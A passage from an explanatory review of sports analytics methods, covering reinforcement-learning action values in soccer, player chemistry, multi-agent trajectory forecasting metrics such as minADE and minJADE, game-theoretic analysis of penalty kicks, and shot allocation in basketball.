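- the number of steps the ball spends in the attacking third.

These expected totals are called successor features. If *h* is the list of totals and *θ* the list of weights, the Q-value is

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = *h*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) · *θ*

Ide and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for shot value, −0.5 for danger and 0.2 for each step in the attacking third. If a run led to 0.04 of shot value, 0.01 of danger and 12 steps in the attacking third (invented totals), its Q-value would be 1.0 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 12 = 2.435.

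An analyst can see where such a value comes from more easily than with a single unexplained number. Here, nearly all of it comes from time in the attacking third. The totals are invented, but under these definitions attackers' Q-values are likely to depend mostly on how long the ball stays near the opponents' goal. At ten steps a second, each attacker earns 2 points for every second in the attacking third, whereas a shot can earn at most 1 because its EPV is a probability.

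The shot value also goes only to the player who shoots. If a striker's decoy run sets up a teammate's shot, the model can credit the run only through the other two features or the striker's own later shots. The 2025 paper instead gave every player on the team the same reward.

The weights can be changed after training. In one example, raising the weight on the attacking third from 0.2 to 1.0 changed a player's highest-valued movement from backward-right to forward-right. Ide and colleagues treat this as a sensitivity check, because the successor features still describe how players behaved in the recorded matches. A team that cared more about the attacking third would play differently, which would change the successor features too.

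### Varied rankings and correct values

With the same state description, the baseline ranked forward movement highest in 99.21% of off-ball states. Under the new model, the direction that most often ranked highest did so in only 17.63%.

The baseline result is useless as advice, since attackers sometimes need to drop back, hold their position or move wide. The new model's rankings also looked sensible in several situations that Ide and colleagues examined. Forward runs had high values when a player had open space ahead, but supporting positions had the highest values when a teammate had already moved into that space.

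But as Ide and colleagues acknowledge, variety does not prove that the rankings are tactically correct. A program that ranked the nine off-ball options at random would put each one first about 11% of the time, so its top choices would be even more varied than the new model's. The examples in their paper help to rule out pure randomness, but they are a few selected scenes.

The other tests are inconclusive. Temporal-difference error measures how far a model's value for one step is from the reward plus its own value for the next step. The tactical state description gave a lower error than raw positions in both models, but the error is calculated only for actions that players took, and the two models' errors are on different scales. Ide and colleagues also compared average Q-values for the 20 clubs with each club's xG over the 2024 season. The correlation was −0.37 for the baseline and 0.29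 for the new model. With only 20 clubs, either correlation could easily be due to chance. Even a reliable positive correlation would not be surprising, because clubs that keep the ball near the opponents' goal tend to have more good shots.

It is also unclear how much the equilibrium idea contributed to the varied rankings, because the two models differ in their networks, rewards and training procedures. Ide and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

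Nor does the method compute an equilibrium. To do so, it would have to estimate every player's policy and check that no player could gain by changing it. With five options for the player on the ball, nine for each of the other ten attackers and ten for each of the eleven defenders, there are about 1.7 × 10²¹ joint actions at every step. Ide and colleagues instead train the successor features towards

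*z*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*ᵢ′)

where *z*ᵢ is the player's current features and *a*ᵢ′ is the action the player took next in the recorded match. This is close to what Nakahara and colleagues did. Other players still enter through the state and through what happened next, so the values describe what tends to follow an action when everyone behaves as J1 players did in 2023. They would be equilibrium values only if those players were already in equilibrium, which the method does not test.

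Values for defenders are even less certain because the state description omits the shape of the defensive line and how well defenders cover for one another. Ide and colleagues warn against treating those rankings as accurate.

### Pairs and lines

Coaches choose groups of players, and the best group may not consist of the players with the highest individual values. Player chemistry is the amount by which two players do better together than their separate contributions would predict. In terms of marginal contributions, it is what B adds when A is playing minus what B adds when A is not:

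chemistry = [*v*(A and B) − *v*(A)] − [*v*(B) − *v*(neither)]

Suppose a hockey line with average forwards breaks even on expected goals. Replacing one forward with A gives the line an advantage of 0.3 expected goals per 60 minutes, replacing one with B gives it 0.2, and adding both gives it 0.9. The chemistry between A and B is (0.9 − 0.3) − (0.2 − 0) = 0.4. Calculating it requires results for all four combinations. If A and B always play together, there are no results for the line with only one of them. Even with all four results, if a coach uses the pair mainly against weak opponents, some of the 0.4 will reflect the opposition.

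Action values can suggest how two teammates work together. When Schulte and colleagues calculated ratings for the 2014–15 NHL season, Jori Lehtera had scored 8 goals and his linemate Vladimir Tarasenko 20, but Lehtera ranked first in the league for goal impact and Tarasenko fourth. The researchers suggest that Lehtera created chances that Tarasenko finished, as a center often does for a winger. This is plausible, but the ratings add up the values of each player's own actions and do not show whether Lehtera would have created as much for another linemate.

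Fernández and colleagues studied partnerships more directly, using EPV to measure the value that David Silva, an attacking midfielder, and each of his Manchester City teammates added together in 2014/15, both on and off the ball. They then looked for the team that would get the most from him. Going from pairs to a team requires assuming how the partnerships combine, since two teammates who each work well with Silva may want to run into the same space.

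Data are even scarcer for choosing whole lines. Twelve forwards can form 220 different trios, and a coach who kept the same four lines all season would provide data on only four of them. A model can predict how the other trios would perform by adding up the players' individual values, which leaves out chemistry, or by assuming that chemistry depends on playing style and using data from similar players.

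Choosing the line with the highest estimate also tends to select one whose value has been overestimated. Suppose all 220 trios are equally good, but each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 goals per 60 minutes. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.8 goals too high, so a coach who tries that trio will probably see it do worse than estimated, even though the estimates are correct on average.

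### Judging what players rarely do

All these methods face the problem of offline policy evaluation, or judging a new policy from records of old ones. If the new policy chooses an action more often than the old one did, an analyst can give more weight to the recorded cases where players took it. For a whole sequence of play, the weight is

*w* = Π π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_old(*a* | *s*)

where Π multiplies the ratios for every step and π is the probability of the joint action. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of each sequence's result multiplied by its weight.

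Suppose two attackers usually wait outside the penalty area for a cross, and each runs to the far post 5% of the time. If they decide independently, both run there on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of crosses, or one in 400. A coach wonders whether both should run there on half of crosses. In a season with 400 crosses, the analyst can expect only one example, with a weight of 0.5 / 0.0025 = 200. The estimate would depend almost entirely on whether that one cross led to a goal. If the pair had never made the run together, the old probability would be zero and the formula could not be used.

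If a third attacker makes the run equally rarely, the expected frequency falls to one in 8,000. More matches help only a limited amount, because data from other clubs involve different attackers. Weights also multiply from one step to the next, so a policy that differs slightly at every step can soon produce sequences very different from the recorded ones.

A fitted model avoids these extreme weights by estimating the value of rare actions from more common ones. Its estimate for the two attackers then depends on what it treats as similar. If most far-post runs in its data were made by one attacker alone, it may value two simultaneous runs highly because each was good separately, even though the attackers would get in each other's way.

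The records can also be misleading about actions that players take often, because players choose partly on information that the data omit, such as a shout or a glance. If attackers run to the far post mainly when they notice that the goalkeeper is off balance, the run will look more valuable than it would be if they made it routinely.

Finally, opponents would adapt to the new policy. In the worked example, the pass to the winger was worth 0.032 because the defender followed the striker. If the striker made the same run in every attack, the defender might learn to stay, and the pass would be worth 0.008 again. Match data can show how defenders respond to an occasional run, but not how they would respond once they expected it.

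## Predicting and imitating how players move together

To value a run that players rarely make, an analyst has to predict how everyone else would respond to it. Trajectory forecasting models could help. They predict where the players and the ball will be over the next few seconds from their positions over the last few. Many learn by imitation, copying recorded movements instead of looking for actions that bring a reward. This avoids the problem of rare goals, because every frame of tracking data is an example to copy.

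### Ghosting

Analysts can draw the predicted players on screen beside the real ones, a technique called ghosting. *Data-Driven Ghosting using Deep Imitation Learning* (Le, Carr and colleagues, 2017) trains a model on a season of soccer tracking data to predict how a league-average team would have defended in a given situation. The paper compares this to baseball statistics that rate a player against a standard replacement. In one example, Fulham created a chance against Swansea with an expected goal value of 69.1%. The estimate against league-average ghosts was 71.8%, so a typical team would have defended about as badly as Swansea did.

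Schmid, Blauberger and Lames applied ghosting to defenders in American football, using tracking data from a full NFL regular season. Tuyls and colleagues define ghosting differently, as showing where players *should* have moved. A model that copies recorded play can only show where players would typically have moved, which may not be where they should have.

### Which player is which

A tracking file lists the players in some order, and a neural network treats each place in the list as a separate input. If the third player is a left-back in one match and a striker in the next, the network cannot learn a consistent role for the third place. Training a separate policy for each named player would leave little data for each policy. Listing players by position is better, but positions change during play, as when a midfielder covers for a left-back who has gone forward.

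Le, Yue and colleagues (2017), in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, learn the roles and the policies together. They start with rough versions of both and repeat three steps until the predictions stop improving:

1. Assign each player in a clip to a role, with one player per role.
2. Train a policy for each role to copy the players assigned to it.
3. Let the policies play out the clip together, and refit the description of the roles to the resulting movements.

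A hidden Markov model describes the roles. It gives the positions and movements likely in each role, and the chance that a player switches from one role to another.

Roles have to be assigned to the whole team at once. Suppose player X has a 60% chance of being the left-back and a 40% chance of being the centre-back, while for player Y the chances are 90% and 10%. Each player is most likely to be the left-back, but only one of them can have that role. The better assignment is Y as left-back and X as centre-back, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 is larger than 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Le and colleagues use a more complicated cost function, but they also choose the best assignment for the team as a whole.

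Each policy must also work when the others make errors, so during training it receives the positions they predicted, not the true ones. Training starts with predictions one step ahead and gradually extends to ten steps (one second of soccer).

Le and colleagues first tested the method on a game in which four predators have to surround one prey on a grid. Each expert predator always took the same side of the prey, but the learning program was not told which. The experts failed in 2% of test games. Policies trained with role learning failed in 8%, and policies trained with arbitrary labels failed in 70%, even though the researchers made the prey easier to catch for the policies with arbitrary labels. However, the game suits role learning because every expert kept one role.

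The soccer experiments used 45 professional matches, cut into 7,500 sequences averaging about 18 seconds. The policies controlled the defending team's ten outfield players, while the attackers and the ball followed their recorded paths. Learning roles substantially reduced the average distance between the predicted and real defenders. A single network controlling all ten defenders did about as well as ten separate policies. However, each separate policy received everyone's positions, including those of players a real defender could not see, so this result does not show that real defenders can coordinate without central control.

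The method learned roles that matched a common formation, without being given role labels. Much of what it learned about coordination may therefore be how to keep a formation.

### Redirecting the ball

An analyst can change part of a recorded play and see what a forecasting model predicts. Tuyls and colleagues trained a network on 9.6-second clips to predict the defenders' movements in the second half of each clip from everyone's movements in the first half. They dealt with the role problem more simply than Le and colleagues, by shuffling the order of the players during training. When they redirected the ball into the penalty area, the model predicted that the goalkeeper would chase it.

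A real goalkeeper would probably have done the same, but the prediction does not establish causation. The network learned which defensive movements usually accompany which ball movements, and in real matches each influences the other. A midfielder may pass to the left because a defender is already moving to the right. A model trained to imitate such plays could learn to associate passes to the left with defenders moving right. If an analyst then redirects a pass to the left, the model may predict a defensive movement that the pass would not cause.

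The altered play is also inconsistent because the model predicts only the defenders, while the attackers still run in response to the original ball path. Since no real goalkeeper faced the new path, researchers can check the model's accuracy only on unaltered clips. Accuracy on those clips would not show that the model correctly predicts responses to an altered path, because players chose most of the original passes partly based on where the defenders were going.

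Deflections might be a better test because they change the ball's path for reasons less related to the defenders' plans. Researchers could check whether a model predicts players' reactions to deflections as well as it predicts their reactions to ordinary passes.

Tuyls and colleagues use the goalkeeper only as an illustration. They acknowledge that such models do not yet account for how the score, the time remaining or the teams' relative strength affects players' responses to one another.

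### Two ways to score a forecast

A single forecast can be poor when players have several good options. Suppose two attackers always split for a cross, one to the near post and the other to the far post, but vary who goes where. A model that makes one forecast and minimises its squared error will predict that both run to the middle, where neither ever goes. Researchers therefore often have a model produce several forecasts, usually 20, and score only the one closest to what happened.

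They can choose the best forecast separately for each player or once for the whole scene. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the average distance between player *i*'s real and predicted positions in forecast *j*, and let *N* be the number of players. Then

minADE = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

minJADE = minⱼ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *d*ᵢⱼ

minADE, the minimum average displacement error, takes each player's best path from any forecast and then averages over the players. minJADE, the joint version, averages over the players within each forecast and then takes the best forecast.

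Suppose player A runs to the near post and player B to a spot 4 metres away, toward the far post. Forecast 1 sends both players to A's spot, and forecast 2 sends both to B's. To keep the example simple, count only where they end up:

| | Error for A | Error for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0 m | 4 m | 2 m |
| Forecast 2 | 4 m | 0 m | 2 m |

minADE takes A from forecast 1 and B from forecast 2, so it is 0 m, a perfect score. minJADE is 2 m. In both forecasts the attackers get in each other's way, so a model can have a perfect minADE without ever predicting a sensible pair of runs.

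minJADE can also be misleading. A third forecast might send A to B's spot and B to A's. The attackers would then be properly spread out, but each would be 4 metres from where they really went, so this forecast would score worse than the two in which they collide. Teoh (2026), in *Coherent Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting in Team Sports with CausalTraj*, accordingly describes joint metrics as measuring the accuracy of a scene rather than its coherence.

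### CausalTraj and MoFlow

Teoh's model, CausalTraj, predicts movement in basketball a fifth of a second at a time. Each step depends on everything before it, so a predicted pass can affect how the defenders move next. At each step the model produces eight versions of how all the players and the ball might move, with a probability for each, and draws one at random. Everyone's movement comes from the same version, which helps keep related movements together.

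MoFlow, a leading model from 2025, predicts the whole forecast period at once. With its standard training, it generates a good set of possible paths for each player but does not learn which paths fit together across players.

Teoh compared these and older models on the NBA's SportVU data. The models received two seconds of play and made 20 forecasts of the next four seconds. The errors are averages over the ten players and the ball:

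| Model | minADE | minJADE |
|---|---|---|
| GroupNet (2022) | 0.95 m | 2.12 m |
| LED (2023) | 0.81 m | 1.63 m |
| MoFlow (2025) | 0.71 m | 1.69 m |
| MoFlow, trained on joint error | 0.89 m | 1.72 m |
| CausalTraj | 0.77 m | 1.34 m |

MoFlow is the most accurate per player, but CausalTraj's joint error is about 21% lower than MoFlow's. LED is clearly worse than MoFlow per player but slightly better jointly.

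Training MoFlow on joint error did not improve its minJADE, so the comparison does not seem unfair to the standard version, even though that version was not built to produce whole scenes. Teoh had to assemble its scenes by combining every player's first path, then every player's second path, and so on. Teoh found that the version trained on joint error produced scenes that looked more coherent and that its average forecast improved, although its best forecast did not. This is further evidence that minJADE misses part of what makes a scene coherent.

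CausalTraj's advantage also depends on the sport. In two-second forecasts of American football, its better version had a joint error of 1.12 yards, against 1.16 for MoFlow. Some of its basketball forecasts are still physically implausible, with players dribbling a ball too far away from them.

Capellera, Rubio and colleagues (2026), in *Heteroscedastic Diffusion for Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling*, found a similar split on the NBA data. Their model's error was higher than MoFlow's per player (0.84 m against 0.71 m) but slightly lower jointly (1.47 m against 1.52 m). They report a much lower joint error for MoFlow than Teoh did, possibly because they combined its paths differently. CausalTraj's joint error of 1.34 m is lower than that of either model.

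Choosing the best of 20 forecasts requires knowing what happened, so a coach planning for the next match cannot do it. When Capellera and colleagues picked one of their model's forecasts at random, the joint error rose from 1.47 m to 2.01 m. Using a second network to rank the forecasts without seeing the outcome reduced the error to 1.81 m.

### What this means for claims about coordination

Many forecasting models have components that represent interactions between players, but a low minADE is not evidence that such a model has learned how players coordinate. In the NBA results, the model with the lowest per-player error ranked third or lower at predicting whole scenes. Earlier models may still have learned something about coordination.

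Le and colleagues' soccer result avoids this problem because they scored a single forecast, for which minADE and minJADE are the same. But they still measured average distance, which they acknowledge does not fully reflect the quality of the policies. They had no equivalent in soccer of catching the prey, so they also relied on looking at the predicted movements.

A model can achieve a low joint error without learning how players react to one another. Players who all watch the ball will move together even if they ignore each other, and a model can predict this movement well from the ball alone. To test whether the ball is the whole explanation, researchers could give a model the ball's future path and check whether adding a teammate's future movements improves its forecast for a player. An improvement would show that the ball is not the whole explanation, but it would not prove that the player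 was reacting to the teammate, since both might be following the same opponent or a rehearsed plan.

### Imitating a team's style

Wen and colleagues made the task harder in TacSIm, their benchmark based on Premier League broadcasts. A model receives only the first frame of a clip and has to generate the rest of the play in a soccer simulator. They tested five existing imitation methods on clips from matches left out of training.

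To compare the generated play with the real one, they divide the pitch into a grid. One score is the number of cells that both plays occupied, divided by the number that either occupied. The other compares the patterns of movement across the cells. They average the two, and 100% is a perfect match. With 150 cells, each about 7 metres wide, three of the methods scored as follows:

| Method | First 3 seconds | First 10 seconds |
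|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, which copies each action directly | 37.9% | 8.6% |
| The role-learning method of Le and colleagues | 43.0% | 26.4% |
| CoDAIL, which allows for correlated policies | 50.9% | 28.4% |

CoDAIL trains its policies to produce play that a second network cannot distinguish from real play. In tests by Wen and colleagues, CoDAIL and role learning both beat behavior cloning on all five grids and over all three durations. This might suggest that modelling the connections between players helps, although the methods also differ in other ways.

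Wen and colleagues score only the ball's path. They argue that players' paths are too noisy to compare, because players change roles and the camera often loses them. A model could therefore put ten players in unrealistic positions and still score highly if the ball's path was right.

The benchmark also rewards reproducing a particular attack, which is different from imitating a style. If a team attacks down both wings equally often, a model that has learned this will send the ball down the wrong wing about half the time and get a low score. A better test of style would compare many generated attacks with many real ones, for example by how often the team uses each wing and how far apart its defenders stand.

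### Would another pass have been better?

Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Monte Carlo Pass Search*, use forecasts to compare a pass with others the player could have made. They work with the seven open German matches from Bassek and colleagues, using five for training, one for tuning and one, Bochum's 3–0 win over Leverkusen in May 2023, for testing. They evaluate each pass in four steps:

1. Infer the speed, direction and spin of the kick from the ball's recorded flight.
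2. Generate 256 slightly different kicks, which represent better and worse executions of the same pass, and 256 very different ones, which represent other options.
3. For each kick, forecast how the players move while the ball travels, who touches it next and how the ball leaves that touch.
4. Estimate the possession value at that point, looking ten seconds ahead.

The execution rating compares the real pass's value with those of 256 slight variations. If the pass is worth at least as much as 192 of them, it is at the 75th percentile. Small changes to one lofted pass by Leverkusen's Florian Wirtz produced a wide range of values, so a coach who looked only at whether the pass succeeded would not see how precise it had to be.

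The ratings depend on the accuracy of the models behind them, and seven matches are very little data. Kang and Narasimhan could infer the kick accurately for only 512 passes, so they left out the others. Their value model was worse at recognising moments that led to a shot than a public model that uses only the ball's location. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.73 and the public one 0.78, although their model's probabilities were closer to the outcomes on average. Kang and Narasimhan still used their own model, assuming that it had learned something beyond the distance to goal.

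They also report only per-player errors for the movement forecasts. Their minADE was 2.4, about half the 5.0 they got by assuming that each player's velocity stays constant. A joint error would be more informative here, because the value of a pass depends on whether the receiver reaches the ball before the defender, and with minADE the receiver's path may come from one forecast and the defender's from another.

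Even accurate forecasts could favour the pass that the player actually made. The model receives about 2.6 seconds of play from before the kick. By the end of that time, the intended receiver may already be running, while another teammate, not expecting the ball, may be standing still. If the player had meant to pass to that teammate, the two might have exchanged a glance and the teammate might have started running too. The forecast changes only the kick, so it cannot include these earlier differences.

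The 256 very different kicks are also a weak comparison because many are passes no professional would try, so a player can beat the kicks' average without choosing well. Kang and Narasimhan say future versions should use more realistic options, such as passes aimed at particular teammates.

### Typical play and better play

Imitation is most useful for finding patterns that nobody has labelled. Le and colleagues recovered a formation from unlabelled movements, and an analyst could use a similar model to find when players swap roles or which teams differ most from the rest of the league. A coach can also compare a player with a ghost, the model's prediction of where others would be in the same situation, and see, for example, that a left-back is usually 3 metres deeper.

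The league average can be misleading. If half the teams respond to a pass by pressing the ball and the other half by dropping back, a model that makes a single forecast may produce defenders who move forward a little and stop. No team defends like this, and doing so would probably work worse than either approach. Training on one club's matches would avoid mixing styles but leave much less data.

An imitation model can also predict a player well without distinguishing between possible intentions. A centre-back who steps forward with a striker may be marking that striker or trying to catch another attacker offside, and the movement can be the same in most recorded plays. The two intentions would produce different movements if the striker did something unusual, such as running back toward the halfway line, but a model has few examples of that to learn from.

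For the same reason, a model that copies professionals will also copy their common mistakes. If most teams leave the far post unguarded when defending a cross, the ghosts will too. A club that had found a better way to defend would differ from its ghosts, but so would a badly organised club, so the distance from the ghosts would not show which club defended better. An analyst could compare the possession value of the two defences, or ask coaches to judge them, as researchers did with the corner-kick system TacticAI. But if the better defence is rare, a value model's training data will also contain few examples of it.

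## Game theory tested on penalties, shot selection and drafts

Models that imitate recorded play cannot show how opponents would adapt to a new tactic. Researchers use game theory to address this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. A whole soccer match is far too large a game to solve, but they have made more progress on small parts of a sport, such as penalty kicks, how teammates share shots, and how rival clubs draft new players.

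### Solving the penalty game

At a penalty, one player shoots from 12 yards and only the goalkeeper may defend. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. He treated each one as a game in which both players choose a side at the same moment. Most players find it easier to kick across their body, so a right-footed kicker's natural side is the left of the goal from the kicker's view. Kicks to the centre count as natural, because professionals told him they found those kicks as easy as kicks to their natural side.

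Kickers scored on these percentages of penalties:

| | Keeper goes to non-natural side | Keeper goes to natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to non-natural side | 58.30% | 94.97% |
| Kick to natural side | 92.91% | 69.92% |

As in Littman's grid game, an opponent can exploit a predictable player, so in equilibrium both players use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities.

Let *g* be the probability that the keeper goes to the non-natural side. A kicker's chance of scoring is then

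non-natural side: 58.30*g* + 94.97(1 − *g*) = 94.97 − 36.67*g*

natural side: 92.91*g* + 69.92(1 − *g*) = 69.92 + 22.99*g*

If one of these were higher, the kicker would always choose that side. The keeper's equilibrium mix therefore makes them equal, so 59.66*g* = 25.05 and *g* = 0.420.

The kicker's mix must likewise make the keeper indifferent between the two sides. If *k* is the probability of a kick to the non-natural side, kickers score on 92.91 − 34.61*k* per cent of penalties when the keeper goes to the non-natural side, and on 69.92 + 25.05*k* per cent when the keeper goes to the natural side. Setting these equal gives *k* = 22.99 / 59.66 = 0.385. At equilibrium, kickers score 79.6 per cent of the time.

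| Share going to the non-natural side | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeepers | 41.99% | 42.31% |
| Kickers | 38.54% | 39.98% |

(The preprint by Tuyls and colleagues gives 67.0% instead of 69.92% for the case where both choose the natural side. This is probably a slip, as it would put the keeper's equilibrium share at 44.7%.)

The observed frequencies are very close to equilibrium, and the players lost very little through the small differences. Against the observed keepers, a kicker who always chose the natural side would have scored less than one extra goal per 1,000 penalties. A keeper who always went to the non-natural side would have conceded about five fewer goals per 1,000. These figures assume that opponents would not have noticed and adapted.

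### Individual players

Averages can hide players who are not mixing. If half of kickers always shot left and the other half always shot right, the group would look random, but a keeper who knew the kicker would never have to guess. Palacios-Huerta therefore also ran separate tests on each of the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had been involved in at least 30 penalties.

Equilibrium play implies that a player succeeds equally often on both sides. At the 5% significance level, the data contradicted this for three of the 42 players, when chance alone would produce about two. Equilibrium play also implies that a player's next choice does not depend on earlier ones. People asked to produce random sequences in experiments usually alternate too often, and an earlier study found the same in the serves of professional tennis players. Only two of the 42 soccer players had sequences that looked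 non-random on the main test.

The tests are weaker for individual players than for the group. One kicker scored on 93% of kicks to one side and 69% to the other, but he had taken only 40 penalties, so the test did not reject equal success rates. Pooling the players makes the test more powerful. Palacios-Huerta calculated that if opponents had chosen each side half the time, his combined test would have detected it with a probability of 70% for kickers and 92% for goalkeepers. The evidence is fairly good that these players as a group were close to equilibrium, but it doesn't establish that any particular player was.

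### More penalties and more actions

Tuyls and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12,399 penalties taken between 2011 and 2017 in leagues in Europe, the Americas and Asia. They found similar scoring rates and again found frequencies close to equilibrium. Neither side could have gained more than 0.4%, or about four goals in 1,000 penalties, by changing its strategy.

The fit was worse when they used left, centre and right as the actions. The directions here are from the keeper's point of view:

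| | Right | Centre | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickers, equilibrium | 47.8% | 11.6% | 40.6% |
| Kickers, observed | 45.4% | 6.1% | 48.5% |
| Keepers, equilibrium | 44.1% | 17.8% | 38.1% |
| Keepers, observed | 47.5% | 8.9% | 43.6% |

Kickers shot to the centre, and keepers stayed there, about half as often as in equilibrium. Solving the game from the scoring rates in the preprint gives somewhat different equilibrium shares for the centre, about 14% and 16%, but these are still higher than the observed shares. The same scoring rates imply that, against the observed keepers, a central kick would score about 89% of the time and a kick to either side 82% or 83%. That is a much larger missed opportunity than 0.4%, and it does not show up in the two-action game because central kicks are counted there as natural.

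Tuyls and colleagues argue instead that players think in terms of natural and non-natural sides, not left and right. They found that, in this version, left-footed and right-footed kickers score at different rates when the keeper guesses correctly, so combining the two groups mixes different games. Their argument explains why left and right are poor labels, but not why so few players used the centre.

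Bransen, Janssen and Davis (2025), in *Stop Guessing*, added actions that depend on the opponent's movements. Some kickers watch the keeper before choosing a side, and some keepers delay their dive to read the kicker's run-up. Palacios-Huerta had assumed that both players must commit at the same moment because the ball takes only about 0.3 seconds to arrive, but Bransen and colleagues put the flight time at 0.5 to 0.6 seconds. In their 7,872 penalties, kickers waited for the keeper to move on 20.6% of kicks, close to the equilibrium share of 21.1%. Keepers dived late on 38.5% of the kicks for which experts had recorded the timing, far below the equilibrium share of 87.1%.

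In this version, kickers should choose the centre only after seeing the keeper move, but on 11.5% of kicks they chose it without watching the keeper. In the game with left, centre and right, they should kick to the centre more often. Any claim that professionals play an equilibrium therefore depends on which actions the analyst includes in the game.

It is also unclear whether keepers were wrong to dive early. Given the observed mix of kicks, the scoring rates in *Stop Guessing* imply that kickers score 72% of the time when the keeper dives late and 80% when the keeper dives early to the non-natural side. But a late dive has a shorter reach, and only some goalkeepers can do it well. Those who dived late may have been the ones who could, in which case the others would not save as many penalties by copying them. Bransen and colleagues therefore stopped looking for one equilibrium and built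 a simulation that adjusts its advice to a particular goalkeeper's reach.

### Why penalties reveal little about teamwork

Palacios-Huerta chose penalties because they avoid most of the complications of team sport. The ball starts in a fixed place, the kicker and goalkeeper each make one choice, and the result is immediate. The rules keep everyone else outside the penalty area, so nobody can make a decoy run or misread a teammate, and there is no credit to divide among teammates.

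Equilibrium is also less informative about teammates. If the two attackers waiting for a cross succeed only by running to different posts, either way of dividing the posts between them is an equilibrium. Choosing posts by coin toss is an equilibrium too, even though they pick the same post half the time, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The penalty game has only one equilibrium, so Palacios-Huerta could compare it with what players did. With teammates, a researcher also has to explain how they settle on one equilibrium and assess whether it is a good one.

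Tuyls and colleagues say that most game theory about football concerns penalties because they are easy to analyse. They expect most of the benefits of game theory for football to go unrealised until researchers move on to open play.

### The price of anarchy

Basketball players face a simpler cooperation problem when they decide who should shoot. *The price of anarchy in basketball* (Skinner, 2009) compares it to traffic. Suppose ten drivers can take a highway that always takes ten minutes, or an alley that takes as many minutes as there are cars in it. The alley is never slower, so all ten drivers take it, and each spends ten minutes. If five took the highway, the average would be 7.5 minutes. The price of anarchy is the difference between the average time when all drivers choose the best route for themselves and the lowest possible average, here 2.5 minutes.

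In Skinner's analogy, possessions are cars and players are roads. The more a star shoots, the less successful each shot becomes, since the star takes harder shots and the defence pays more attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a star who takes a share *x* of the team's shots succeeds with probability 0.60 − 0.30*x*, and the other four players always succeed 45% of the time. The team's overall success rate is

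*F* = *x*(0.60 − 0.30*x*) + (1 − *x*) × 0.45 = 0.45 + 0.15*x* − 0.30*x*²

If the team gives the ball to whoever has the higher success rate, the star's share of shots will rise until the two rates are equal. That happens when 0.60 − 0.30*x* = 0.45, so *x* = 0.50. The best share is where the slope of *F* is zero, which means 0.15 − 0.60*x* = 0, so *x* = 0.25.

| Star's share of shots | Star's success rate | Team's success rate |
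|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 45.0% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 46.2% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 46.9% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 46.2% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 45.0% |

At a 50% share, the team does no better than if the star never shot. The price of anarchy is about 1.9 percentage points. At the best share, the star is still clearly the better shooter but should not shoot more, because an extra shot lowers the success rate of the star's other shots. The marginal return, which accounts for this, is 0.60 − 0.60*x*. It equals the teammates' 45% when *x* is 0.25 and falls to 30% when *x* is 0.50.

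Skinner used the NBA guard Ray Allen as an example. From Allen's season averages, excluding his first three years, Skinner estimated Allen's scoring efficiency (half the points per shot, adjusted for free throws) as 0.75 − 0.62*x*, where *x* is his share of the team's shots. If his four teammates have a constant efficiency of 0.50, Allen would match them by taking 40% of the shots, but the team would score most efficiently if he took only about 20%. Reducing his share to that level would raise the team's efficiency from 50% to 52.5%. This would be a substantial gain, since the standard deviation among NBA teams that season was only 1.6 percentage points.

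A team can even improve by losing a player. Skinner constructs a play for two guards and a centre in which the team scores 33% of the time if it always chooses the most promising option. Without the centre, the same strategy scores 37.5% of the time. The centre is still useful, because the three players score 43% of the time with the best mix of options. The equivalent effect in traffic research is Braess's paradox, in which closing a road speeds up traffic.

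As Skinner acknowledges, these examples make it plausible that teams waste shots but are not evidence that they do. A player's share of the team's shots rarely varies enough to measure how efficiency falls as that share rises. Allen's averages also come from different seasons, with different teammates and at different ages.

Skinner also points out that "Nash equilibrium" is a loose label here. His drivers each want a short journey for themselves, but teammates who care only about the team's score would not be in equilibrium at a 50% share, because the star could unilaterally raise that score by shooting less. Players who end up at that share must either be comparing the wrong numbers or care about something besides the team's score, such as their own points.

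### Equal averages or equal margins

Equal success rates are a sign of good play in the penalty game but of bad play in Skinner's model. This is because every extra shot by the star in Skinner's model lowers the star's average, whereas one more penalty to the left doesn't make a kicker's other left-sided kicks worse, as long as keepers don't change their mix. Average and marginal returns are therefore the same in the penalty game.

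Which returns the team should compare depends on why the star's average falls. If the star is taking harder shots, the team should compare marginal returns. If the only reason is that defenders move toward the star, this is a game between attack and defence, like the penalty, and average returns should be equal in equilibrium. Both probably happen to some extent in real games. Skinner's curve assumes a fixed defensive response, and he accepts that letting defenders choose their response might weaken his conclusions.

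Skinner and Goldman (2015), in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball*, argue that tests of average returns, like those in soccer and baseball, are unlikely to show whether basketball teams share their shots well. In 2014–15, Kyle Korver of the Atlanta Hawks produced about 1.40 points per shot, while his team averaged 1.09 per possession, yet he took less than a tenth of the team's shots. The Hawks may have made a serious mistake, or Korver's average may have been so high because he shot only when he was open. To tell which, an analyst would need to know how well he would have done on the shots he turned down. Skinner and Goldman describe one method that uses the shot clock, which limits how long a team has to shoot. As time runs out, players have to take shots they would otherwise refuse, and the results give some idea of how their efficiency falls when they are less selective. Skinner and Goldman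 still list measuring this decline as a prominent challenge.

### Shots within a lineup

Sandholtz, Mortensen and Bornn (2019), in *Measuring Spatial Allocative Efficiency in Basketball*, studied 224,567 shots from the 2016–17 NBA season. Across the whole court, players who shot more often scored, if anything, slightly fewer points per shot. Within each region, however, players who shot more often scored more points per shot. The results differ because big players score efficiently near the basket but rarely shoot from anywhere else.

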